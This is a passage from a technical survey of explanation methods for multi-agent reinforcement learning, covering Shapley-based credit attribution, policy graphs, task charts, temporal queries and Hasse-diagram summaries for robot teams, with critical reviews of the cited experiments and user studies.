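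Exact Shapley values require the reward of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ agents, which means 32 coalitions for five agents and more than a million for 20. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the calculation for one time step took about two hours with 20 agents.

Their alternative, Agent Importance, makes one copy of the environment per agent at every step. In agent $i$'s copy, agent $i$ does nothing for that step while the others act normally. The score is the average difference in the team's reward,

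$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r^t - r^t_{-i}\bigr)$$

where $r^t$ is the actual reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ the reward in the copy. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested the measure in a foraging game and a simulated warehouse. It correlated strongly with the Shapley values and with individual rewards that the simulator recorded but the agents never saw. The Shapley values ranked the agents somewhat more consistently.

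Agent Importance is still a removal score, so it gives each robot 10 in the lifting example and 0 in the button example. It also misses delayed effects, because it only compares rewards within the same step. Suppose B carries a box across the warehouse and hands it to A, who delivers it. If the team is rewarded only for the delivery, making B idle for any single step doesn't change the reward at that step, so B's score is zero.

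Lu and colleagues compared removal scores with Shapley values across their language-model teams, and the rank correlations averaged between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the type of intervention. Removal used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. But on a benchmark of office tasks, where two agents had the same role, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50, because most agents' removal scores were close to zero. Removal seems to be a reasonable shortcut for ranking agents as long as they can't do each other's work.

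Knowing which agents interact can also reduce the number of coalitions that have to be simulated. The Myerson value starts from a graph whose links connect players that can cooperate directly. If a coalition splits into disconnected pieces, its reward is defined as the sum of what the pieces earn separately. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game. Suppose four robots work as two pairs in separate rooms. Only six of the 15 non-empty coalitions have to be simulated, the four single robots and the two pairs, because the rewards of the others are sums of these. If the graph links every robot to every other, all 15 have to be simulated.

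Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022), in *Towards a more efficient computation of individual attribute and policy contribution*, treated agents' attributes as players alongside their policies to show which skills an agent needs for its role. Their example is a strong defender with poor shooting accuracy whom a manager uses as the only forward. They needed this reduction in computation because the attributes added many players. In their simulation, three agents, each with one policy and four attributes, made 15 players and therefore 32,768 coalitions. An agent whose policy was absent took no action, and an absent attribute was set to zero. They based the graph on the rules of the game, and report that the Myerson values were statistically equivalent to the Shapley values and took less computation.

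This result depends on having the right graph. If the robots in the two rooms share a charging station, the pairs affect each other, and a graph without that link will give wrong values with no sign that anything is missing. Large graphs can also still require too much computation. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of estimating the values by sampling.

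### Credit learned during training

Many training methods already divide the team's reward among the agents, but the resulting numbers serve a purpose other than explanation.

COMA, a method from 2018, calculates an agent's credit as the estimated value of the team's joint action minus the average value over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the agent's own policy. Suppose B lifts, and A lifts half the time and waits otherwise. When A lifts, its credit is 10 − 5 = 5, which encourages it to lift more often. Once A always lifts, the average is also 10 and its credit is 0. This is the right training signal, since there is nothing left to correct, but as an explanation it would mean that a fully trained robot contributes nothing.

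Value decomposition has a different problem. It doesn't determine each agent's share of the reward, because each agent's values only have to rank its actions correctly. In one version, VDN, the agents' values add up to the team's. A and B could each have a value of 5 for the joint lift, but raising all of A's values and lowering all of B's by the same amount could give 10 and 0, or 13 and −3, without changing which actions they choose.

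Some training methods aim to learn Shapley values directly. Ruggeri and colleagues tested one of these, SQDDPG, in a deterministic chase with three predators, where they could compute the exact values by simulating all eight coalitions. SQDDPG's learned values were only slightly closer to the exact ones than random numbers were, while values estimated from simulated episodes were much closer. They tested only one environment, but one reason they give for the result would apply more widely: learned credit is accurate only if training went well, and users often want an explanation because they suspect it didn't.

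Some newer training methods also use the term "Shapley value" loosely. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit for teams of language-model agents as an approximation of the Shapley value, but computes it by masking one agent at a time, which would give both robots in the button example zero credit. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) uses the actual formula, but its stability guarantee assumes a convex game, in which a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. The button example isn't convex, because the second robot to join adds nothing. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses a multimodal model to compare the agents' contributions. It relates its scores to Shapley values only under idealized assumptions and doesn't claim to recover them in practice.

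### Coalitions that never occurred in training

Shapley values also depend on how agents behave in coalitions they may never have experienced. The formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a StarCraft battle of 27 marines against 30, the case where one marine fights beside 26 idle ones counts as much towards its value as the case where the whole team fights. As with random masking, any mistakes the marine makes in the unfamiliar situation of fighting alone affect its score.

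Idle agents make this worse because, as Mahjoub and colleagues note, an agent that does nothing can block its teammates' paths and still appears in their observations. A robot might wait indefinitely for a motionless partner, though it would not wait if the partner were absent. Training the team with agents that occasionally drop out would make it familiar with small coalitions, but it would also change the policies that the user wants explained.

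Asking a language model to predict what would happen without an agent avoids running these coalitions, but the predictions are unreliable. Lu and colleagues found that they were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases on their planning benchmark, usually because the model predicted that the team would succeed without the agent when it actually failed.

The split also depends on whether robots in a smaller coalition keep their trained policies or retrain. In the lifting example, A's trained policy is to lift, so A earns nothing without B, and each robot's value is 5. If A could retrain for working alone, it would learn to put out the fire and earn 4, which would change the values to 7 for A and 3 for B. The equal split describes what the present policies contribute, which is what a post hoc explanation should report. The 7–3 split is more useful to someone deciding which robot to buy, but computing it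 for a large team would mean training a new set of policies for every coalition.

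## Summarizing and questioning a centrally controlled team

Shapley values can show that a robot contributed half of a team's reward, but not which tasks it did, in what order or with whom. To find out, an analyst can record the team's behaviour as a graph, condense the graph into a chart, and use it to answer questions in words. Researchers first developed these methods for one agent, but the methods also apply to a team under central control, since the controller counts as one agent. However, the number of possible states grows so fast with the number of robots that the analyst has to decide what to leave out.

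### A graph of abstract states

A trained agent may encounter millions of states, so a graph with a node for each one would be unreadable. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) therefore group states that the agent treats alike into abstract states. In their abstract policy graph, each node shows an abstract state and the action the agent takes there, and each arrow shows the probability of moving to another abstract state. A user can follow the arrows to see what the agent is likely to do next.

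The method needs the policy, an estimate of the future reward from each state, and a record of past transitions, which can come from training. It also needs a list of features with yes-or-no answers, such as "item 3 is in stock".

1. Discard the recorded transitions in which the agent did something the final policy would not do.
2. Put the remaining states into one group for each action.
3. In each group, measure how much each feature affects the expected future reward.
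4. Find the feature with the largest effect in any group, and split that group into the states where the answer is yes and those where it is no.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no feature's effect exceeds a threshold.
6. Count how often the transitions lead from each group to each of the others.

The measure in step 3 is

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_1$ is the average future reward over the group's states in which feature $f$ is true, $p_1$ is the share of such states, and $q_0$ and $p_0$ are the same quantities for the states in which it is false. Suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle and its partner is nearby in half of the group's states. If the expected reward is 9 with the partner nearby and 1 without, the importance is (1 − 9) × 0.5 = −4. Only the size matters, so with a threshold of 1 the method would split the group.

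Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task, in which an agent makes items from other items. The largest version had more than a billion states, but the number of abstract states grew more slowly than the number of items. With 15 items and transitions from only 10% of the states, the method correctly identified which features mattered in a given state over 93% of the time. The graph also predicted the agent's later actions reliably when the outcomes of actions were certain. When outcomes were partly random, its accuracy fell steadily the further ahead it predicted. They report no user study.

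The method can miss rare dangers because of its threshold. In these tests the threshold was 1, the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Topin and Veloso interpret a feature's importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches. But the square root in the formula is never more than 0.5 and is much smaller for rare features. A feature that is true in 1% of a group's states has an importance just below 1 even if it lowers the expected reward by 10. The method would then leave the dangerous states in the same group as the safe ones.

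### Answering questions with a Boolean formula

Someone with a specific question may not want to search a graph for the answer. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots answer questions from the people they work with. It works for hand-written control programs as well as learned policies, and an operator chooses which variables the answers can refer to.

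To answer "When does the robot do this?", the system finds the states in which the robot takes the action and looks for the shortest formula that covers them and excludes the others. It uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, which merges descriptions that differ in only one feature. Suppose robot A lifts an obstacle in two kinds of state:

- A detects the obstacle, B is nearby, and there is a fire.
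- A detects the obstacle, B is nearby, and there is no fire.

Since A lifts with or without a fire, the two descriptions merge into "A detects the obstacle and B is nearby". A sentence template then turns this into "A lifts when it detects the obstacle and B is nearby".

To answer "Why doesn't the robot do this now?", the same algorithm looks for the shortest description that fits the present state but none of the states in which the robot takes the action. If B is absent, the answer is that A doesn't lift because B isn't nearby. To answer "What does the robot do when there is a fire?", the system only has to look up the robot's actions in the matching states, without finding a formula.

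### One graph for the whole team

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted both methods to teams. In their main example, a drone and two ground robots move around a grid that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing the obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can put out the fire. Each robot has two features for each task: whether it detects the task in a neighbouring square, and whether it is completing the task at that step. A joint abstract state lists the values of these features for all the robots.

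While the trained team runs, the program counts how often each joint action leads from one joint abstract state to another. Three robots with six features each give 18 yes-or-no variables, so there are $2^{18}$ = 262,144 possible joint abstract states. The team reached only 63 of them, partly because many combinations are impossible and partly because a trained team tends to repeat itself. A team of 19 robots in a simulated warehouse reached only 114. The resulting graphs are small enough to store and search, but the one for three robots has 577 transitions, too many for a person to read.

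Boggess and colleagues don't use Topin and Veloso's importance measure to merge states, which has an advantage for teams. Suppose two robots, A and B, can each wait at the left or the right door, all four combinations are equally common, and the expected reward is 10 if they are at the same door and 0 otherwise. The average is 5 whichever door A is at, and the same is true of B, so both position features have an importance of zero. If the controller chose the same joint action in all four cases, the importance measure would never separate the coordinated states from the uncoordinated ones. A graph that keeps every combination of features separate distinguishes them automatically.

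These methods may not require central control. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), which presents a method for agents with only partial views, describes the earlier work as limited to centralized teams. But the robots in the earlier experiments were trained with an algorithm that the 2025 paper classes as decentralized at execution. The analyst needs a record of what every robot was doing at each moment, and a simulator can supply one whether or not the robots are centrally controlled.

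### From the graph to a task chart

To summarize the graph, Boggess and colleagues look for the most probable path from the start to a state in which all the tasks are done. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method for finding the shortest route through a network, adds up lengths instead. They therefore give each transition the length

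$$e(s,a,s') = -\log T(s,a,s')$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are joint abstract states, $a$ is a joint action and $T$ is the transition's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and the minus sign makes likely transitions short, so the shortest path is the most probable one.

The program then keeps only the steps at which a robot completes a task. In the example, a path of eight states becomes a chart with three columns.

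| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Victim | – | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | – |

If two robots have the same task in the same column of the chart, they did it together. The program detects this when both receive a reward for the task at the same step, so it can miss other kinds of help. If B hands A a box and only A receives the reward for delivering it, the chart will show A working alone. If the simulator gives one reward to the whole team, the analyst will have to find out who did the task from another source.

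The most probable path may also be unusual. Suppose the team begins with the fire in 40% of runs and always continues in the same way. In the other 60%, it begins with the obstacle and then takes one of three equally likely routes, each occurring in 20% of runs. The most probable path begins with the fire, although most runs begin with the obstacle. Adding features makes such a mismatch more likely because it splits similar runs into more paths. Counting how often each task order occurs across runs would avoid the problem.

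The path's probability also has to include how often the controller chooses each joint action. Boggess and colleagues report only that they computed $T$ by counting frequencies, and their 2023 paper defines it as the probability of the next state given the action. Under that definition, an action the controller takes one time in a thousand would have a length of zero if it always led to the same state, so the "most probable" path could consist of rare choices. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes graphs that store the probabilities of the action and its result separately, so an analyst can multiply the two. According to the same paper, earlier work extended such graphs to a trained agent that cooperates with another trained agent, or with one that imitates a human player.

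### Leaving out irrelevant robots and features

Applying Hayes and Shah's method directly to the joint graph gives poor answers. One question was when the drone rescues the victim. The program's answer was that the drone does so when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. The answer mentions two irrelevant tasks and leaves out that a ground robot has to help.

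The answer is also far broader than the evidence for it. Its condition is true in 98,304 of the 262,144 possible joint abstract states, but the team reached only 63 states in total. Many of the unreached states may be impossible, but a user can't tell from the answer which states the team reached.

Boggess and colleagues therefore add a filter based on what the analyst knows about the tasks. For the rescue question, the filter makes three changes.

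- It keeps only the robots that could take part. Here this means all three, since either ground robot can help the drone.
- It keeps only the features about the victim, two for each robot.
- It counts a state as a match only if the drone and a ground robot can both perform the rescue action there.

One filtered answer from their study is, roughly, that robot III rescues the victim when it detects the victim and robot I or robot II does too.

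The filter reduces the 18 variables to 6, which saves a great deal of time. A condition can require each variable to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so $n$ variables give $3^n$ possible conditions. The filter therefore cuts the number of conditions from $3^{18}$, about 387 million, to $3^6$, which is 729. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows almost as fast as the number of conditions. The table gives the time needed to answer a "when" question.

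| Task | Robots | States reached | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 72.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | Over 1 hour | 31.4 ms |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | Over 1 hour | 73.6 ms |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 3.3 s | 82.7 ms |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | Over 1 hour | 3.9 s |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | Over 1 hour | 0.2 s |

Without the filter, the method is already impractical for four search-and-rescue robots. "What" questions always took less than 25 milliseconds, with or without the filter, because they don't need a minimal formula.

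The filter also determines part of the answer. It counts a rescue only if the drone and a ground robot act together, because the analyst has stated that a rescue takes both. If the drone sometimes rescued victims alone, the program would put those states among the ones without a rescue, and the answer would still include a ground robot. The answer therefore shows the conditions under which the robots cooperate, such as both detecting the victim, but not whether a rescue requires cooperation.

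Leaving out features can also make different situations look identical. If the team rescues the victim when there is no fire nearby but deals with the fire first when there is one, the two situations differ only in features that the filter removed, so no formula over the remaining six variables can distinguish them.

"What" questions have a similar weakness. The unfiltered answer to "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?" is that it can rescue the victim, move or wait. The filtered answer is that it will most likely rescue the victim. But the program counts only actions that the analyst has marked as relevant. If rescuing were the only such action, that answer would be the same even if the drone usually flew away.

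### Whether the charts and answers help people

Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists and asked them questions about search-and-rescue teams. Each participant used both versions of each kind of explanation, on different questions, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

| Explanation | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Task chart | 1.8 of 2 |
| Animation of the same path | 0.9 of 2 |
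| Answers with the filter | 5.2 of 6 |
| Answers without the filter | 2.3 of 6 |

Participants rated the filtered answers higher on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. They answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts as with the animations, but rated the charts significantly higher only on completeness.

The statistical tests seem to have treated every answer as independent. The paper reports 462 degrees of freedom for the summaries and 1,390 for the queries, each two fewer than the number of answers (116 × 4 = 464 and 116 × 12 = 1,392). A paired test on participants would have 115 degrees of freedom. Answers from the same person aren't independent, since someone who reads carefully will tend to get several right, so the reported tests overstate the amount of evidence. Correcting this probably wouldn't change the conclusion. If the reported standard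 deviations are right, a paired test on participants would give a $t$ value above 9 in both comparisons, even under the least favourable correlation between the two versions.

What the questions measured matters more. One asked which robots were required to remove an obstacle. The chart shows this directly, while someone watching the animation has to notice which robots were there at the right moment. Some questions about the written answers asked what a robot would do "based on the explanation". These test whether people can read and apply an explanation, which is useful to know, but people could also answer them well using a clearly written false explanation.

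### Asking about the order of tasks

A user who has seen the chart may wonder why the team doesn't do the tasks in a different order. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) extends the method to such questions. The user names some tasks, the robots that should do each one, and the order. For example, they might ask why the team doesn't have robots I and II clear the obstacle first and then have robot II put out the fire alone. The team may do the other tasks at any time.

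The graph for these questions records which tasks each robot has completed so far. The program translates the user's plan into a formula of temporal logic, a kind of logic for statements about sequences of events:

$$\varphi = P_{>0}\,[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond \cdots))]$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are tasks with their assigned robots, $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $\wedge$ means "and", and $P_{>0}$ means "with a probability above zero". The formula is true if some path through the graph completes $\tau_1$ and later $\tau_2$. A model checker, a program that searches all the paths, determines whether such a path exists.

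If no path in the graph satisfies the formula, the team might still be able to carry out the plan, because the graph contains only recorded behaviour. The program therefore collects more runs where they are most likely to help. It scores each point in the graph by how many of the user's tasks the team has completed correctly by then, and abandons any path that has already violated the plan. It restarts the simulator from a recorded state at the highest-scoring point, choosing the least-sampled point when scores are equal, and lets the trained team continue. It then adds the results to the graph, checks the formula again, and works down the scores if necessary.

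If the plan still fails, the program explains the first failure, changes the plan to fix it, and repeats the process until the revised plan is possible. Suppose the user asks for this plan:

1. Robots I and II remove the obstacle.
2. Robot I rescues the victim.
3. Robots II and III put out the fire.

The plan fails at its first task, removing the obstacle. The program uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to compare the states in which the team removes the obstacle with the others, and finds that robots II and III had always put out the fire by then. It explains that the team must put out the fire before removing the obstacle, and moves the fire task to the front of the plan. The revised plan fails at the rescue, because robot I has only ever rescued the victim together with robot III. The program explains this too and adds robot III to the rescue. The plan now matches a path in the graph, so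 the program stops.

The word "must" is too strong here. The program has data only on what this policy does, and the same record could arise in two ways. The fire might physically block the way to the obstacle, or the robots might have learned to deal with the fire first. Retraining could change the order in the second case but not in the first. A user can't tell from the explanation which case applies.

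### When "yes" and "no" can be wrong

The paper claims that the team can carry out any plan the program reports as possible. According to the proof, every transition in the graph corresponds to at least one recorded decision. But a path can combine transitions from different runs, and those transitions might not all be possible in a single run.

Suppose in some runs the robots put out the fire, remove the obstacle, open a door and run out of power. In other runs they remove the obstacle first, then put out the fire, open the door and still have enough power to rescue the victim. If the same robots do each task, both kinds of run reach the same abstract state once the door is open, because the state records which tasks each robot has done but not the order. The graph therefore contains a path from fire to obstacle to door to rescue, although the team may never be able to follow it. An analyst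 could check a "yes" answer by looking for a complete run that matches the plan.

A "no" answer is also uncertain. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that it is correct only with high probability, and only if the program collects enough extra runs. They used ten extra runs in their experiments. If each run had an independent 5% chance of revealing the missing behaviour, all ten would miss it about 60% of the time.

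The method was reasonably fast in four simulated tasks with up to nine agents. Confirming a possible plan took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds. Explaining an impossible one took from 2.2 seconds to about two minutes, because it required extra runs and repairs to the plan. The model checker's worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the number of tasks in the question, so a long plan could take much longer. The longest plan in the experiments had eight tasks.

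In the user study, 88 people saw the team's original plan, an alternative, and an explanation of why it would fail. They then judged whether a third plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with explanations adapted from a single-agent method. The reported degrees of freedom are 87, so this time the statistical test used participants as its units.

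People given the single-agent explanations averaged less than the 2 of 4 they would have expected from answering "yes" or "no" at random. Those explanations covered only the first failure in a plan. In a sample question, they covered the need to deal with the fire before the obstacle but not robot I's need for help with the rescue. The third plan put the fire first but sent robot I to the rescue alone, so it looked feasible. A partial explanation can therefore leave people worse off than guessing. The comparison is weaker evidence of how useful the complete explanations are, because the researchers chose questions that required the missing information and included no group without explanations.

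Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher on understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability, but not on completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people couldn't judge completeness because they didn't know how many failures a plan contained.

### What the analyst has to supply

All these methods depend on features that somebody has chosen. Topin and Veloso's method selects the important ones automatically, but only from the list it receives. In the 2022 method for teams, the analyst supplies the features and the rules about which robots and actions each task needs. The 2023 method needs less input from the analyst, because it builds its features from the list of tasks and finds patterns of cooperation in the rewards. But its features can't express conditions such as a robot's position or battery level.

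Suppose the controller has both robots lift the obstacle only when B's battery is full, and there is no feature for the battery. States that differ only in B's battery level then have the same features. The 2022 method counts a state as a match if the team ever takes the action there, so its answer will be that the robots lift whenever they both detect the obstacle, which is false when the battery is low.

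Adding a battery feature would solve the problem, but each new feature adds one variable per robot. With five robots, this would multiply the number of possible conditions by $3^5 = 243$. The filter could keep this number manageable for other questions, but for this one the analyst would have to mark the battery as relevant, which would require already knowing most of the answer.

A test on new runs could at least reveal that something is missing. Topin and Veloso measured how well their graph predicted the agent's later actions, and an analyst could do the same with a team's joint actions. Boggess and colleagues report no such test in the 2022 or 2023 paper. If the graph predicts a lift and the robots often do something else, the analyst knows the features are inadequate and can look for what distinguishes the runs where the prediction failed.

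## Summarizing agents that act on their own partial views

The methods in the previous section need a record of what every robot was doing at each moment, but in a real building each robot may bring back only its own log. Suppose robot A's log shows that it put out a fire and then helped lift an obstacle, while robot B's shows that it rescued a victim and then helped lift the same obstacle. Neither log shows whether the fire or the rescue came first, so an analyst can't reconstruct the joint states the earlier graphs need.

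The usual model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) defines it as a process in which agents can't explicitly share information and each acts on its own history of actions and observations. The agents still act synchronously, since the next state depends on their joint action. Boggess and colleagues drop this assumption too in their work on decentralized teams, so their robots have no shared clock.

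A joint graph would be awkward even with a clock. If three robots each do two tasks that don't affect the others, the six tasks can finish in 90 different orders. A joint graph needs a separate path for each order that occurs, although the orders differ only because of chance timing.

### Joining the robots' task lists

Boggess and colleagues summarize an episode as a Hasse diagram, a graph in which an arrow from one task to another means the first came earlier. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown. The method assumes that a joint task ends at the same moment for every robot involved.

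1. Use the rewards and state changes in each robot's log to list the tasks it completed, in order.
2. Draw a start node, then go through the robots one at a time.
3. For each task on a robot's list, add a node if the diagram doesn't have one yet, and write the robot's name on it.
4. Draw an arrow to the task from the robot's previous task, or from the start node if this is its first.
5. When all the lists are in, delete any arrow whose ends a longer path also connects.

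In the example, A's list gives the chain from start to fire to obstacle. B's list adds a node for the victim. The obstacle already has a node, so B's name goes on it beside A's. The finished diagram has two branches that meet:

- start → fire (A) → obstacle (A and B)
- start → victim (B) → obstacle (A and B)

The fire and the rescue both came before the obstacle, but no path connects the two. There was nothing to delete in step 5.

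Suppose B helped with the obstacle first and rescued the victim afterwards. B's list adds an arrow from start to obstacle and another from obstacle to victim. The first arrow is redundant because the path through the fire already leads from start to obstacle. Deleting it leaves a single chain of fire, obstacle and victim. Although neither robot did both tasks, we now know that the fire was out before the rescue, because the joint lift of the obstacle appears in both logs.

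Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram made from one episode never puts a robot's tasks in the wrong order, and that each robot's full list of tasks appears as a path. These guarantees depend on careful labelling, because the algorithm looks tasks up by name. If two fires share a name, robots that put out one each will seem to have worked together, and a robot that puts out one before the obstacle and the other after it will create a loop in the diagram.

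### Answering with "must" and "may"

To answer questions such as "When does A put out the fire?", the method makes a diagram for each of many episodes and finds the node for the task in question. It lists any task with no path to or from that node as an uncertain condition. The method then applies the Boolean minimization from the previous section, treating uncertain conditions as true. The answer uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for uncertain ones.

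In the first version of the example, the answer for the obstacle is that the team must put out the fire and rescue the victim before removing the obstacle. The answer for the fire is that the team may need to rescue the victim before putting out the fire.

This "may" covers both the case where the victim is blocking the way to the fire, so the rescue has to come first, and the case where the two tasks are unrelated. As in the previous section, "must" describes what the team did rather than what the task requires.

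Answers about what happens next are less reliable. The algorithm counts a task as a certain successor if it came directly after the given task in any of the episodes. Suppose the team always starts with the obstacle, then does the fire and then the victim in half the episodes, and the victim and then the fire in the other half. The algorithm will answer that both tasks come next after the obstacle, although only one of them does in any episode. In a foraging game with nine tasks, the list of certain successors had eight entries, as many as there were other tasks, so it gave the user almost no information.

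### Comparison with one graph per robot

Boggess and colleagues knew of no existing method for summarizing decentralized policies, so they adapted CAPS, a method for single agents, for comparison. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) describe how CAPS uses a decision tree to condense an agent's states into a small graph with descriptions in ordinary language. Boggess and colleagues made one graph for each robot and placed the graphs side by side. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, these graphs had 534 nodes in total, while a Hasse diagram had 8.

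A Hasse diagram has 8 nodes, one for each of the seven tasks and one for the start, but it covers only one episode. The 534 nodes cover 100 episodes and nine robots, or about 59 nodes per robot. All 100 episodes produced different Hasse diagrams, so showing them all would take 800 nodes.

Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but no diagram is the most frequent when each occurs only once. They also point out that the number of arrows took only six different values across the 100 diagrams. This is weak evidence of regularity, since two diagrams with the same number of arrows can assign the tasks to different robots.

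The separate graphs have a more serious problem than their size. Suppose a team's episodes fall into three types.

| Share of episodes | A's task | B's task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fire | Victim |
| 30% | Victim | Fire |
| 30% | Obstacle | Fire |

The fire is the most likely task for both robots, at 40% for A and 60% for B. A user who reads the two graphs side by side will conclude that the robots usually fight the fire together, though they never do. Each Hasse diagram comes from a single episode, so it can't combine behaviours that never occurred together.

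To answer questions, Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot's graph and merged all the resulting conditions. The table compares the number of conditions in answers to "when" questions.

| Setting | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions in the merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9 robots, 7 tasks) | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging (9 robots, 9 tasks) | 13 | 11 | 104 |
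| Warehouse (4 robots, 19 tasks) | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates (7 robots, 6 tasks) | 8 | 3 | 20 |

In the warehouse, all 153 conditions were uncertain. The merged answer was worse because it presented 267 conditions as certain, but neither answer was usable. Boggess and colleagues attribute the result to the robots' highly asynchronous execution. The diagrams suggest, more specifically, that the robots never shared a task, since they had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, as four separate chains would produce. Without a joint task to connect the logs, the method can't order one robot's deliveries relative to another's.

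Even rough timestamps would help. If the robots' clocks agree to within a minute and two deliveries were an hour apart, the analyst knows which came first. A simulator usually records the exact order, so an analyst with access to one could add it to the diagram, though the order might be different in another episode.

### Two small user studies

In the first study, 20 people answered questions about which robots did a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness, although they had learned their scores before giving the ratings.

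Participants saw the new summaries as a table of robots and tasks with a list of rules about the order of the tasks, not as Hasse diagrams. These summaries covered the three most frequent plans. The separate graphs looked like flow charts, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the information about coordination and how much from the layout.

In the second study, 21 people read answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about four robots with four tasks. They then made predictions, for example about whether a robot would succeed at a rescue in a new situation. They did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question, and rated these answers higher on all seven scales.

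These gains come partly from the questions used. In one question, participants had to select every task that could follow a given one. The new answers listed tasks that might follow, while the comparison answers listed only tasks that were certain to follow, so people who read the comparison answers carefully could still get the question wrong. The study shows that people can understand and use a "may" condition, and that they took no longer to do so. It is weaker evidence that the new method is better than other possible methods, because the researchers adapted both comparison methods themselves from work on single agents.

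### Finding what several agents do together

Task lists leave out how a team moves between tasks, and in some games that movement is the strategy. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the actions themselves, but it needs a common clock because it starts from the joint action at every time step.

1. Record many episodes of the trained team, noting each agent's action, the time and whether the team won.
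2. Store the joint actions in an episodic memory, a network that keeps explicit patterns. If a new event is similar enough to a stored pattern, it joins that pattern. Otherwise it becomes a new one. The network then groups whole episodes in the same way.
3. Divide a stored episode into short intervals and average the events in each.
4. In each interval, keep only the actions that at least $M$ agents perform.
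5. Merge neighbouring intervals that now look the same.

The average in step 3 is

$$x = \frac{\sum_j T_j\, w_j}{\sum_j T_j}$$

where $w_j$ is a stored event and $T_j$ measures how well its time matches the interval. If an agent moves west for most of the interval, west dominates the average.

Wai and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft scenario in which four tanks fight an enemy group on the way to a single target. The memory formed 8,012 event patterns and fewer than 50 episode patterns from 1,000 episodes with 37,647 joint actions. With $M = 2$, one winning episode became an eight-line script. In it, the tanks move away from the enemy, spread out to the north and south, move away again, advance, and then attack the four enemies one after another.

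Two examples from an earlier version of the method, in *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2023), show what step 4 removes. In one interval, the averaged actions of the four tanks were south, north, north and south. The final summary gave only "south, north", so a reader can't tell which tanks went which way. In a later interval, three tanks attacked one enemy while the fourth attacked another, and the summary left out the fourth tank.

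This may not matter for four identical tanks, and MEASE assumes that all agents are of the same kind, but it would matter a great deal for a rescue team. If a drone searches for victims while two robots lift an obstacle, a threshold of two removes the drone's search from the summary. If every robot has its own job, the summary is empty. Lowering the threshold to one keeps every action, but the summary still doesn't show which agent performed it.

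### Running the summary as a script

Wai and colleagues checked the summary by having the tanks follow the script instead of their trained policy. The script won 93.2% of battles and the policy 93.7%, so the script achieved over 99% of the policy's win rate. The abstract instead reports 93% of the original performance, which is actually the script's win rate.

Replacing "south, north" with "west, north" in the script's first spreading move reduced wins to 88.1%, and changing the next move as well reduced them to 69.9%. Without the spreading moves, the script won 19.8%. These results are more informative than the near-tie because they show which part of the script the wins depended on.

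The near-tie is less impressive than it looks. The script specifies what to do at each time and ignores what the tanks see, so it can work only if battles unfold in much the same way each time. The altered moves match the script for the single-target scenario, which Wai and colleagues rate as low in randomness. They report no win rates for scripts in their other scenarios. In one of these, three agents balance a ball on a platform and the objects start in random places, so a fixed list of moves is unlikely to suit every episode.

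A script may also win as often as the policy without describing how the policy makes its decisions. The trained tanks might retreat because they see the enemy approaching, while the script has them retreat at step 1 whatever they see. The two would behave the same way unless the enemy arrived late, in which case the script would retreat before the trained tanks did.

Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to watch ten battles, first without explanations and then with them. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. Participants made no predictions and saw no competing explanation. One statement they rated was that the explanation contained accurate information. They could check this against the tanks' movements but not against the reasons for them.

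### A graph for one player, with the partner in it

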